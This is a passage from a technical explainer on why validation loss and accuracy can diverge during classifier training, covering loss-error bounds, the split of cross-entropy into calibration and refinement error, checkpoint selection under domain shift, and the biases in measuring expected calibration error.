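The formula comes from the smallest excess loss a model can have on an input when it chooses the less likely class. Suppose the true probabilities of the two classes are (1 + θ)/2 and (1 − θ)/2. Choosing the less likely class adds θ to the error. To choose it, a model must give the likelier class a probability of at most 0.5. Within that range, the expected loss is lowest at 0.5, where it equals ln 2. Without that restriction, the lowest expected loss is the entropy of the true probabilities. The difference between these two losses is ψ(θ), and averaging over inputs gives the theorem.

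Since ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, excess error is at most √(2 × excess loss). An excess loss of 0.02 nats allows up to 20 percentage points of excess error, and 0.0002 nats allows up to 2 points. If excess loss goes to zero, excess error must too. Bartlett and colleagues call losses with this property "classification-calibrated", a term unrelated to whether a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. They also proved that ψ gives the best possible bound of this form.

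The theorem is little help in comparing two checkpoints from the middle of training. If excess loss falls from 0.08 to 0.02, the limit on excess error falls from 40 points to 20, but the actual excess error could rise from 3 points to 5 and stay within the limit. Developers also rarely know the best possible loss, so they usually can't calculate the excess loss.

The theorem holds for every classifier, but it is useful only if the excess loss can get close to zero, which a restricted model may prevent. In the one-weight example, every label is certain, so the best possible loss is zero, but no value of w brings the loss below 0.678. Even the simpler limit, loss divided by 0.693, then allows an error rate as high as 98%.

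### Guarantees within a model class

Later researchers studied whether minimising a loss within a given class of models leads to the most accurate model in that class. Long and Servedio (2013) showed in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* that it may not, even when the loss has the older guarantee. They generated ten-class data that a linear classifier could classify perfectly, then trained linear classifiers on 10,000 examples with two losses. Average test accuracy was 87.5% with the loss that had the older guarantee and 94.4% with the loss that lacked it.

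The weaker loss, which is different from softmax cross-entropy, applies a separate logistic penalty to the score of each class, so it keeps pushing down the scores of wrong classes even when the true class is already ahead. The better loss compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes. Long and Servedio also constructed an eight-class problem on which minimising the weaker loss gives an error of at least 20%, although a perfect linear classifier exists. A later paper, *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, found that choosing the set of scoring functions more carefully can fix this failure.

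Long and Servedio studied the case in which some setting of the model ranks the true class first on every example. Softmax cross-entropy compares the class scores with one another, so multiplying that setting's logits by ever larger numbers brings the loss towards zero. Each mistake has a loss of at least 0.693 nats, so any setting with a loss near zero must also have an error near zero. On such data, accuracy can fall for a while as the loss falls, but it must recover if the loss keeps approaching zero. The one-weight model lacks this guarantee because none of its settings ranks the true class first on every example.

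For data that the model can't classify perfectly, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved the first such bound for cross-entropy. It has the form

error − E* ≤ √(2(loss − L* + M)) − M₀

E* and L* are the lowest error and loss within the model class. M is the "minimizability gap", the difference between L* and the average loss we could reach if we could pick a different model from the class for every input. M₀ is the same gap for error. Both gaps are zero if the class contains the best possible classifier, and the bound then has the same square-root form as before.

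In the one-weight example, a large positive w fits the nine ordinary points almost perfectly and a large negative w fits the outlier, so M equals the lowest loss, 0.678 nats. The bound on error is then above 100%, so it rules out no error rate. Mao and colleagues give a better account of when a low loss can be trusted, but the gap is hard to know for a real network and data set.

The square root is typical of common smooth losses, according to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025). It makes the guarantee weak until the loss is very close to its minimum, because excess loss must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on excess error. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses for which the limit is linear in excess loss.

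### Outliers, imbalance and regularization

An improvement on a single outlier can hide a large fall in accuracy. Suppose a network gives one validation example's true class a probability of one in a million, and a later checkpoint raises this to 0.01. The loss on that example falls by 9.2 nats. A borderline answer whose true-class probability slips from 0.51 to 0.49 becomes wrong, but its loss rises by only 0.04 nats. The improvement on the outlier would therefore offset about 230 such errors. In a set of 1,000 examples, accuracy would fall by 23 points with almost no change in loss.

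When classes are imbalanced, always choosing the common class already gives high accuracy, so a model can lose accuracy as it gets better at identifying the rare class. Take 100 card payments, 10 of them fraudulent. An early checkpoint gives every payment a 10% chance of fraud, so it has 90% accuracy and a loss of 0.325. A later one gives 20 payments, 9 of them fraudulent, a 55% chance of fraud, and gives the other 80, one of them fraudulent, a 2% chance. Loss falls to 0.197, but accuracy also falls, to 88%, because the later checkpoint correctly classifies 9 more fraudulent payments but misclassifies 11 legitimate ones.

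Most banks would want the later checkpoint because it finds 9 of the 10 frauds, while the early one finds none. Its only fault is that the 55% fraud probability it gives the suspicious payments is slightly too high. If it had given them their actual rate of 45%, accuracy would have stayed at 90%. Developers can expect this pattern when they give the rare class extra weight in the training loss, because this raises the class's predicted probability above its actual frequency.

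Stronger regularization can produce a change like the one from A to B. Weight decay tends to make the network less confident, which by itself would not change accuracy. But it also makes features that help with only a few examples harder to learn, so the network can misclassify those examples. Guo and colleagues found the best accuracy and the best calibration at different weight-decay settings, but they compared separate training runs. A developer would therefore see the effect when tuning weight decay across runs, and might not see it in the curve from any single run.

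Label smoothing also limits confidence. It replaces the training target of 1 for the recorded class with a slightly lower number and shares the remainder among the classes. With two classes and a target of 0.95, the training loss is lowest when the network gives the recorded class a probability of 0.95, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. A validation mistake at that confidence has a loss of 3.0 nats, compared with 4.6 at 0.99. Validation loss can therefore be lower than in a run without smoothing even if smoothing reduces accuracy, though smoothing can also raise accuracy.

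### Choosing checkpoints under domain shift

The difference between the two measures affects which model a developer keeps. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers that learn from several kinds of image (the source domains) and must then classify a kind they have never seen (the target domain). The data sets were PACS and OfficeHome, which show objects in different visual styles, and TerraIncognita, which has photographs of wild animals from different camera locations. Five training methods, four choices of target domain and nine combinations of random seeds gave 180 runs per data set, each with 51 checkpoints saved over 5,000 training steps.

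The team chose each checkpoint in the table using validation images from the source domains only. Source accuracy comes from those same images, while target accuracy and target loss come from the unseen domain.

| Data set | Chosen by | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target loss (nats) | Mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | accuracy | 76.1% | 60.9% | 4.27 | 2,553 |
| OfficeHome | loss | 74.5% | 60.4% | 1.73 | 1,723 |
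| OfficeHome | ECE | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.19 | 164 |
| PACS | accuracy | 93.7% | 80.7% | 0.78 | 2,656 |
| PACS | loss | 92.7% | 80.0% | 0.69 | 2,176 |
| PACS | ECE | 85.1% | 73.6% | 0.79 | 1,264 |
| TerraIncognita | accuracy | 84.1% | 42.7% | 2.34 | 3,984 |
| TerraIncognita | loss | 83.3% | 42.8% | 2.26 | 3,909 |
| TerraIncognita | ECE | 75.6% | 41.4% | 2.08 | 2,201 |

Choosing checkpoints by loss lowered source accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 points, but target accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The large improvement in target loss on OfficeHome is somewhat uncertain, because a few runs with enormous losses can dominate the average. In one run, two of the selection rules tested led to target losses 73 nats apart. When the team repeated the 180 OfficeHome runs, the checkpoints with the best source accuracy had an average target loss of 2.12, about half the original figure.

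Choosing by ECE failed badly on OfficeHome, where it picked the checkpoint from before any training in 94.4% of runs. OfficeHome has 65 classes, and a new output layer spreads its probability almost evenly among them. Its confidence is then very low and so is its accuracy, which makes the gap between them tiny. The target loss of 4.19 is close to ln 65, or 4.17, the loss from giving every class the same probability. On PACS and TerraIncognita, ECE picked the untrained checkpoint in fewer than 8% of runs, but it still cost more than 8 points of source accuracy. (The study used a smoothed version of ECE that squares the gaps.)

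In these runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came before the most accurate one on average, so accuracy typically rose a little further while the loss got worse, as in the more familiar form of the divergence. Loss and accuracy mostly didn't fall together during training, but both are lower if a developer goes back from the most accurate checkpoint to the one with the lowest loss.

Liu and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps only the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best source accuracy, then picks among them using the loss and a calibration error that covers every class. On OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, this rule lowered the average target loss by 0.030 nats compared with choosing by accuracy alone. Target accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. Across all three data sets, 14% of runs lost at least one point of target accuracy.

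The gain is small compared with that from temperature scaling. In a separate comparison, fitting a temperature on source images reduced the target loss of the most accurate checkpoints from 2.18 to 1.95 without changing their accuracy. For the checkpoints chosen by the compromise rule, it reduced the loss from 2.19 to 1.97, so the rule no longer had an advantage in loss.

### How common is this form?

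Published training curves show loss rising with steady or improving accuracy much more often than they show both falling. A blog post by Huotari includes an example of both falling, in which validation accuracy dropped near epoch 50 while the loss was still falling quickly. Accuracy later recovered to just over 90%, and the loss kept falling until epoch 537. The post doesn't establish what caused the dip.

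Studies of checkpoint choice give only indirect evidence, since they usually report the selected checkpoints, not how the two curves moved between them. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets and a ResNet-50 on two image collections. When training ran to its planned end, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy (or whichever other measure was the goal) often came at least as close to the best test result as choosing by loss. No criterion was best in every case. The result confirms that the lowest loss and the highest accuracy often occur at different checkpoints, whichever comes first. Translation models can also improve in loss while their output gets worse, but that is a separate matter, since people don't judge translations by the share of correct classes.

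Small, brief falls in accuracy are probably common, because accuracy is noisy and borderline examples switch between correct and incorrect throughout training. A lasting fall is probably uncommon in large networks, which can usually fit unusual examples without misclassifying ordinary ones. It is more likely with linear or very small models, rare classes or heavy regularization.

A developer can check whether a fall in accuracy is more than noise by counting how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 validation examples drops by 2 points. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 went the other way, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If the counts were 120 and 100, accuracy would drop by the same amount, but a difference at least that large would occur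 by chance about a fifth of the time.

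## How does cross-entropy split into calibration error and refinement error?

The cross-entropy of any classifier is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error arises when the outputs are assigned the wrong probabilities, and replacing them with the correct probabilities can remove it. Refinement error remains because examples of different classes receive the same output. When validation loss and accuracy diverge, the split shows how much of the change in loss comes from the network's confidence and how much from its ability to distinguish the classes.

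### Deriving the split

Take all the examples that receive the same output s, a list with one probability per class. Let cₖ be the share of these examples that belong to class k. Each example of class k has a loss of −ln sₖ, so the average loss in the group is −Σₖ cₖ ln sₖ. Adding and subtracting Σₖ cₖ ln cₖ gives

−Σₖ cₖ ln sₖ = Σₖ cₖ ln(cₖ/sₖ) − Σₖ cₖ ln cₖ

The last term, with its minus sign, is the entropy H(c). The sum before it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from c to s:

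KL(c ‖ s) = Σₖ cₖ ln(cₖ/sₖ)

This is the extra loss from predicting s when the true frequencies are c. It is zero if the two lists match and positive otherwise, which is why cross-entropy is strictly proper. Averaging over all the outputs gives

expected cross-entropy = E[KL(C ‖ S)] + E[H(C)]

S is the classifier's output on a randomly drawn example, and C is the list of true class frequencies among examples with that output. The calibration error is E[KL(C ‖ S)], and the refinement error is E[H(C)].

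Checkpoint A from the previous section classifies 90 of 100 examples correctly, with confidence 0.99 on all of them. If its accuracy is the same whichever class it predicts, then c = (0.9, 0.1) and s = (0.99, 0.01), with the predicted class listed first. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01), or 0.144 nats, and the entropy of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.325 nats. Their sum equals A's loss of 0.470 nats, apart from rounding.

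Swapping the two lists gives a divergence of 0.071, and the parts no longer add up to the loss. Papers differ in which list they write first. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) puts the output first.

### From weather forecasts to classifiers

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders found the two-part split for the Brier score in 1963. He described forecasting as sorting occasions into groups and then labelling each group with a probability. Refinement error measures how good the sorting is, and calibration error measures how good the labels are. For the Brier score, the squared distance between C and S replaces the divergence, and Σₖ cₖ(1 − cₖ) replaces the entropy.

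Ten years later Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), divided the score into three terms called uncertainty, resolution and reliability. DeGroot and Fienberg extended the idea to any proper score for two outcomes. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved it for every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes:

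expected loss = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Silva Filho and colleagues list "reliability", "validity" and "calibration loss" as names for calibration error. Uncertainty is the loss from always predicting the overall class frequencies, and it is the same for every model. For cross-entropy, resolution is the mutual information between output and class, the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the class. Refinement error is therefore uncertainty minus resolution.

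### Refinement error as the loss after the best relabelling

Berta and colleagues rewrote the split in a form that developers can estimate. Let g be any function that replaces each output with another list of probabilities. Then

refinement error = the lowest expected loss of g(S), over all functions g

calibration error = expected loss of S − refinement error

A function of the classifier's output must give the same result for all examples that share an output. Because the loss is proper, the best probabilities to predict for such a group are its true class frequencies c, which leave a cross-entropy loss of H(c). Bröcker had already shown that predicting these frequencies achieves the best average score available from the information in a forecast. Berta and colleagues used this result to estimate the two parts of the loss. In their method, a developer fits a relabelling function on validation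 examples, then takes the remaining loss as an estimate of refinement error and the reduction in loss as an estimate of calibration error.

Relabelling a classifier's outputs therefore cannot lower refinement error. A one-to-one relabelling, such as temperature scaling, leaves it unchanged because the original outputs can still be recovered. A relabelling that merges different outputs can raise it, as happened when Chidambaram and Ge gave every ImageNet photograph the same confidence.

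Allowing all functions g is too permissive in practice. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, point out that the split holds exactly on a finite test set if the test set is treated as the whole population. But a neural network rarely gives two images the same output. If every output in the validation set is unique, each group of examples with the same output contains one example and has zero entropy, so the entire loss counts as calibration error.

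More data doesn't fully solve this problem. Berta and colleagues proved that if a network never gives two different inputs the same output, its refinement error is as low as that of the best possible classifier, because some extremely complicated function could recover each input from its output and then classify it optimally. Even an untrained network could meet this condition, so the estimate is useful only if g is simple. Berta and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for neural networks, which gives the rescaled loss. Since the best temperature can't do better than the best function, the rescaled loss tends to overstate refinement error.

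### Grouping loss and irreducible loss

Kull and Flach divided refinement error further. Let Q be the true class probabilities given the full input, such as the whole photograph and not just the network's output for it. For cross-entropy,

E[H(C)] = E[KL(Q ‖ C)] + E[H(Q)]

E[H(Q)] is the irreducible loss, which even the best possible classifier would have, because the input doesn't always determine the class. E[KL(Q ‖ C)] is the grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same output to inputs whose true class probabilities differ.

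Their illustration has eight examples and two classes. The first two examples certainly belong to class 1, and the other six each have a 50% chance of belonging to it. Two models assign class 1 a probability of 0.9 on each of the first four examples, although only three of them belong to it. On the last four, two of which belong to class 1, one model assigns it a probability of 0.3 and the other assigns 0.4.

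| | Model saying 0.3 | Model saying 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Grouping loss | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.717 | 0.684 |

The two models group the examples in the same way, so they differ only in calibration error. Their grouping loss comes from giving the same output to two examples whose class is certain and two that are equally likely to belong to either class. Changing an output of 0.9 to 0.75 would make that group perfectly calibrated, but the certain examples would still be mixed with the uncertain ones.

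Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a remedy for each part. Recalibration can reduce only calibration error. Reducing grouping loss requires a model whose outputs keep more of the relevant information, and reducing irreducible loss requires richer inputs or better data. Irreducible loss is the same for every checkpoint on a given task, so any change in refinement error during training comes from grouping loss.

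Grouping loss is hard to measure by itself because Q is unknown. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux proposed a way to estimate a lower bound on it in *Beyond calibration* (2022). Comparing checkpoints doesn't require this estimate, because the irreducible loss is constant and cancels when one refinement error is subtracted from another.

### What changed between the example checkpoints

The table splits the losses of the example networks from the previous two sections. "Early" and "later" are the pair whose loss rose as accuracy improved, and A, B and C are the checkpoints where a lower loss came with lower accuracy.

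| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Later | 92% | 0.378 | 0.099 | 0.279 |
| A | 90% | 0.470 | 0.144 | 0.325 |
| B | 88% | 0.367 | 0 | 0.367 |
| C | 85% | 0.271 | 0.007 | 0.265 |

From early to later, refinement error fell by 0.046 nats, in line with the better accuracy, but calibration error rose by 0.099 nats and more than cancelled the gain. The opposite happened from A to B, where refinement error rose by 0.042 nats and calibration error fell by 0.144 nats.

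C makes five more mistakes than A but has a lower refinement error, because all its mistakes are among its 40 uncertain predictions. If the classes are equally common, C's outputs carry 0.429 nats of information about the class and A's carry 0.368. So miscalibration explains only part of the divergence between loss and accuracy. The rest occurs because refinement error and accuracy measure different aspects of how well a network separates the classes.

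The choice of loss can also change which checkpoint separates the classes better. Recalibration lowers A's Brier score from 0.196 to 0.180, below C's, which stays at about 0.188, but C has the lower cross-entropy after recalibration. Cross-entropy rewards near-certainty more than the Brier score does. Eliminating a 10% error rate in a group of examples saves 47% of the maximum two-class entropy, but only 36% of the corresponding Brier maximum.

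Bröcker described a case in which such a reversal can't happen. If one model's outputs contain all the information in another's, so that adding random noise to them could reproduce the other's statistics, every proper loss ranks the recalibrated versions of the two models in the same order or ties them. A and C don't meet this condition, because neither model's outputs contain all the information in the other's.

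C's advantage also depends on its 60 confident answers reflecting a true error rate of zero, and a small validation set can make a network's confident predictions look better than they are. If the true error rate on examples like these 60 were 2%, C would still have about a 30% chance of getting them all right, but its refinement error would be 0.323 nats, almost the same as A's.

### How far refinement error and accuracy can disagree

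Refinement error limits the lowest error rate anyone could achieve using a model's outputs. Choosing the most common class among the examples with each output achieves this lowest rate. For a calibrated model, it equals the model's own error rate.

With two classes, suppose the less common class makes up a share e of the examples with a certain output. The best choice for that output has an error rate of e, and the entropy is

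h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

This curve bends downwards. Between e = 0 and e = 0.5 it lies on or above the straight line 2e ln 2, which it meets at both ends. Averaging over all outputs gives a limit on each side:

2 ln 2 × error ≤ refinement error ≤ h(error)

The right-hand side is the two-class form of Fano's inequality from information theory. The left-hand side means the error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit this bound to Baladová, to Chu and Chueh, and to Hellman and Raviv.

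| Refinement error (nats) | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.367 (checkpoint B) | 12% | 26% |
| 0.325 (checkpoint A) | 10% | 23% |
| 0.265 (checkpoint C) | about 7.5% | 19% |
| 0.139 | 3% | 10% |

A model with refinement error 0.265 has the minimum error rate of 7.5% if all its predictions are equally uncertain. Its error rate is 19% if it is certain and correct on 62% of examples and no better than chance on the other 38%. C's error rate of 15% is between the two. A and B are as accurate as their refinement errors allow, because each model's error rate is the same at every output.

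These ranges overlap so much that a lower refinement error is often weak evidence that a network makes fewer mistakes. A network is guaranteed to make fewer errors than A only if its refinement error is below 0.139 nats, less than half of A's. Two checkpoints from the same run probably have similar mixes of easy and hard examples, so the one with lower refinement error should also be more accurate more often than these limits require.

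With more classes, a given refinement error allows a wider range of error rates. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) presents Fano's inequality for K classes as an exact maximum of the conditional entropy, which here is the refinement error, at a given error rate. That maximum is h(error) + error × ln(K − 1). At a refinement error of 0.265 nats, the lowest possible error rate is about 4.2% with ten classes and 2.3% with a thousand. The upper limit remains 19%, since a model can still divide its probability between just two classes on its uncertain examples.

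The half-entropy bound is useless for very uncertain models, because it exceeds 100% once refinement error passes 1.386 nats. Another bound, error ≤ 1 − exp(−refinement error), is tighter above 0.693 nats. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* compares the two when all classes are equally likely. With 100 classes, the exponential bound gives exactly the right error rate, 99%, while the half-entropy bound gives 332%.

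### Why the two parts reach their lowest points at different times

Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minima at different points in training, both in image networks and in models for tabular data. The checkpoint with the lowest loss therefore usually can't be best on both. At that checkpoint, a small further step of training changes the two errors by equal and opposite amounts, so if refinement error is still falling, calibration error must be rising just as fast.

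They suggest that this typically happens in deep learning once a network separates its training examples well, because it then becomes overconfident on new examples while refinement error is still falling.

They also worked out a simple case mathematically. Two classes are equally common, and their inputs x follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The model is linear, with weights w and no intercept, so its logit difference is wᵀx. The best possible weights are w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ.

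Two quantities determine how this model performs:

‖w‖ = √(wᵀΣw)

a = 2wᵀμ / ‖w‖

The length of the weights, ‖w‖, is the standard deviation of wᵀx within each class. The quantity a is the distance between the two classes' average logits, in units of that standard deviation. It depends only on the direction of w and is largest when w points the same way as w*. In their slides, Berta and colleagues call ‖w‖ the "confidence level" and a the "expertise level".

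The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Refinement error also depends only on a, and falls as a rises. Calibration error depends on the length too, because the true log-odds of the classes, given the model's output, are

(a / ‖w‖) × wᵀx

The model is therefore perfectly calibrated when ‖w‖ = a, overconfident when ‖w‖ > a, and underconfident when ‖w‖ < a.

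For example, suppose the best possible error rate is 10%, so the largest possible a is 2.56. Early in training, the direction of the weights might give a = 2.05. If their length is also 2.05, the model is calibrated, with an error rate of 15.3%. Later, the direction improves to a = 2.31, which lowers the error rate to 12.4%, but the length grows to 4. The logits are now 1.73 times too large, so predictions given a probability of 95% are right only about 85% of the time. Refinement error has fallen, but calibration error has risen from zero.

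Dividing the later model's logits by 1.73 would remove all its calibration error without changing its refinement error, so the rescaled loss would equal the refinement error. In this setting, no relabelling gives a lower loss than temperature scaling. If the classes are unequal or the data are off-centre, the correction also needs an intercept.

This model can't reproduce the difference between A and C, because error rate and refinement error both depend only on a and so always improve or worsen together. The model accounts only for the part of the divergence that comes from confidence.

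### When each part reaches its minimum first

To find out whether ordinary training separates the two minima, Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression with a penalty of (λ/2) × (the sum of the squared weights). The penalty strength λ replaces training time, since weakening the penalty lets the weights grow, much as longer training does. They let the number of training examples n and the number of features p tend to infinity with p/n fixed.

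The analysis keeps the Gaussian model and also assumes that features are uncorrelated within each class, with variances drawn independently from a bounded, positive distribution. The class means are also random, with the same expected squared size for every feature. Under these assumptions, an earlier result by Mai and colleagues gives the distribution of the trained weights. Berta and colleagues used that distribution to calculate both parts of the loss for every λ.

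In their main example, there were half as many features as training examples, the variances were spread evenly over their range, and the best possible error rate was 10%. Calibration error and refinement error were lowest at different penalties, and the loss was lowest at a penalty between the two. Choosing λ to minimize refinement error and then recalibrating would lower the cross-entropy by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 training examples, repeated 50 times, closely matched the theory.

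The gain grew to as much as 25% for other problems where the two minima were far apart. Which minimum came first depended mainly on how the useful information was spread across the features (a feature with a small variance within each class is more informative, since the classes overlap less on it):

- When most features were about equally informative, calibration error reached its minimum first in almost every case. Berta and colleagues see the same order in computer vision.
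- When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reached its minimum first. They suggest that this might apply to genomics or to the study of tissue samples, but the theory doesn't test that.
- When good and poor features were more evenly mixed, either order could occur, depending on p/n and the difficulty of the task.

If calibration error reaches its minimum before refinement error, choosing the network with the lowest loss typically means stopping too early for the best separation of the classes. If refinement error reaches its minimum first, it typically means stopping too late, after the network has lost some of its ability to separate the classes in exchange for better calibration, which rescaling could have provided after training.

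## How is calibration error measured, and does it track performance by itself?

The most common measure of calibration error is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. ECE is simple to calculate, but the result depends on how a developer groups the predictions and tends to be too high on small validation sets. Even if measured perfectly, calibration error couldn't rank models by performance, because a model that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies has zero calibration error.

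### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram compares confidence with accuracy. To draw one, a developer sorts the validation predictions into bins by confidence (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7, and so on), then plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

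ECE summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) × |accuracy in bin j − average confidence in bin j|

Here nⱼ is the number of predictions in bin j, and n is the total. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) defined this measure with ten bins, along with a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Fifteen equal-width bins later became the most common choice.

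All 100 of checkpoint A's predictions have confidence 0.99, so they fall into one bin. Ninety are right, which gives an ECE of 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09. Checkpoint C has 60 predictions at 0.99, all right, and 40 at 0.60, of which 25 (62.5%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.016. C is much better calibrated than A by this measure, although it is less accurate (85% compared with 90%).

A reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap based on three examples can look alarming. Chidambaram and Ge add a curve to the diagram showing where the predictions are concentrated, and a band around each point showing how much of the loss at that confidence is not calibration error.

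### Top class, each class or the whole list

The ECE defined above checks only the top class. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, set out two stricter versions for K classes, where p is the whole list of predicted probabilities and pₖ is the probability of class k:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ E|P(y = k | pₖ) − pₖ|

whole-list calibration error = E‖P(y | p) − p‖

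The double bars stand for any standard measure of the distance between two lists, such as the sum of the absolute differences.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, use a medical example to explain why the less likely classes matter. A system gives each patient in a group a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of another condition. If half the group have benign tumours, the system passes the top-class check, even if 30% of the group have the aggressive cancer.

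Checking each class separately can also miss errors. In this made-up example, a model produces four different outputs equally often:

| Predicted probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.8 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.7 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |

The top class is always class 3, and its probability is always right. Class 1 is also calibrated, because it occurs in 10% of cases where the model gives it 0.1 and in 20% of cases where the model gives it 0.2. The same is true of class 2. Yet none of the four lists of probabilities is correct, and the absolute errors in each add up to 0.2.

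Researchers mostly report top-class calibration error because it needs far less data. Sorting whole lists of class probabilities into bins would leave almost every bin empty as the number of classes grows. Chidambaram and Ge proved that, for both cross-entropy and the Brier score, the top-class calibration error is never larger than the whole-list error. A high top-class error therefore means that the whole list is miscalibrated, but the list can also be miscalibrated when the top-class error is low.

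### Why ECE is hard to estimate

A perfectly calibrated model that makes 100 predictions in one bin, all with confidence 0.8, will rarely get exactly 80 right. The standard deviation of the observed accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04, and the average absolute gap is about 0.03. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel, and this model gets an ECE of about 0.03 even though its true calibration error is zero. With 25 predictions per bin, the ECE is about 0.06, and with one it is 0.32.

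Wide bins instead bias the estimate downward, because predictions that are too high can cancel predictions that are too low in the same bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true one. They also constructed cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. When they recalibrated VGG16, an image network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. (They took the square root of the average squared gap, and found a similar pattern with ECE.) Finer bins also increase the upward bias, so part of such a rise can be noise.

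One remedy, from meteorology, estimates how much chance alone should add to each bin's squared gap and subtracts it. The estimate is a(1 − a)/(nⱼ − 1), where a is the bin's observed accuracy and nⱼ is its number of predictions. For the bin of 100 predictions above, that is about 0.0016, or 0.04 squared. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this correction, the number of examples needed to estimate calibration error grows with the square root of the number of bins, instead of with the number of bins.

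In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in realistic conditions. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image networks and generated artificial validation sets from those curves, so they knew each simulated model's true calibration error. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width, probably because accurate networks place most of their predictions in the highest equal-width bin.

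This bias can change which recalibration method is chosen. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods for each network, and choosing by ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error in only 3 of 10 cases. Their own estimator, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, gave the same method in 7. In another simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were detectable. A small difference in ECE between two checkpoints on a validation set of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that their calibration differs.

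Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias for both types of bin and found the number of bins that minimizes those bounds. But whichever bins are used, a tiny change in the predictions can still cause a large change in ECE.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a tiny change in a model's outputs can cause a large change in its expected calibration error (ECE). Its example has two equally common inputs, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. A model that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 on both inputs is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs change to 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second, each output always occurs with the same class, and the true ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499. With equal-width bins, the measured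 ECE is about 0.5 if the number of bins is even, because a boundary at 0.5 separates the two outputs, and 0 if it is odd, because they share a bin.

In this example, cross-entropy falls only from 0.693 to 0.691 nats, but the loss goes from being entirely refinement error to entirely calibration error.

### Measures that change smoothly

Błasiok and colleagues proposed defining calibration error as the distance to the nearest calibrated model. For two classes, let f(x) be the predicted probability of class 1, and let y be 1 if the example belongs to class 1 and 0 otherwise. Then

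distance to calibration = the lowest value of E|f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated models g

The model with outputs 0.499 and 0.501 is only 0.001 away from the calibrated model that always outputs 0.5.

This distance depends on the inputs themselves, so a developer can't calculate it from predictions and labels alone. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) recounts a proof that no such method can determine it more precisely than within a quadratic factor, so an estimate near 0.0001 might correspond to a distance of the order of 0.01. The smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, achieves this precision:

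smooth calibration error = the highest value of E[w(f(x)) × (y − f(x))] over all allowed functions w

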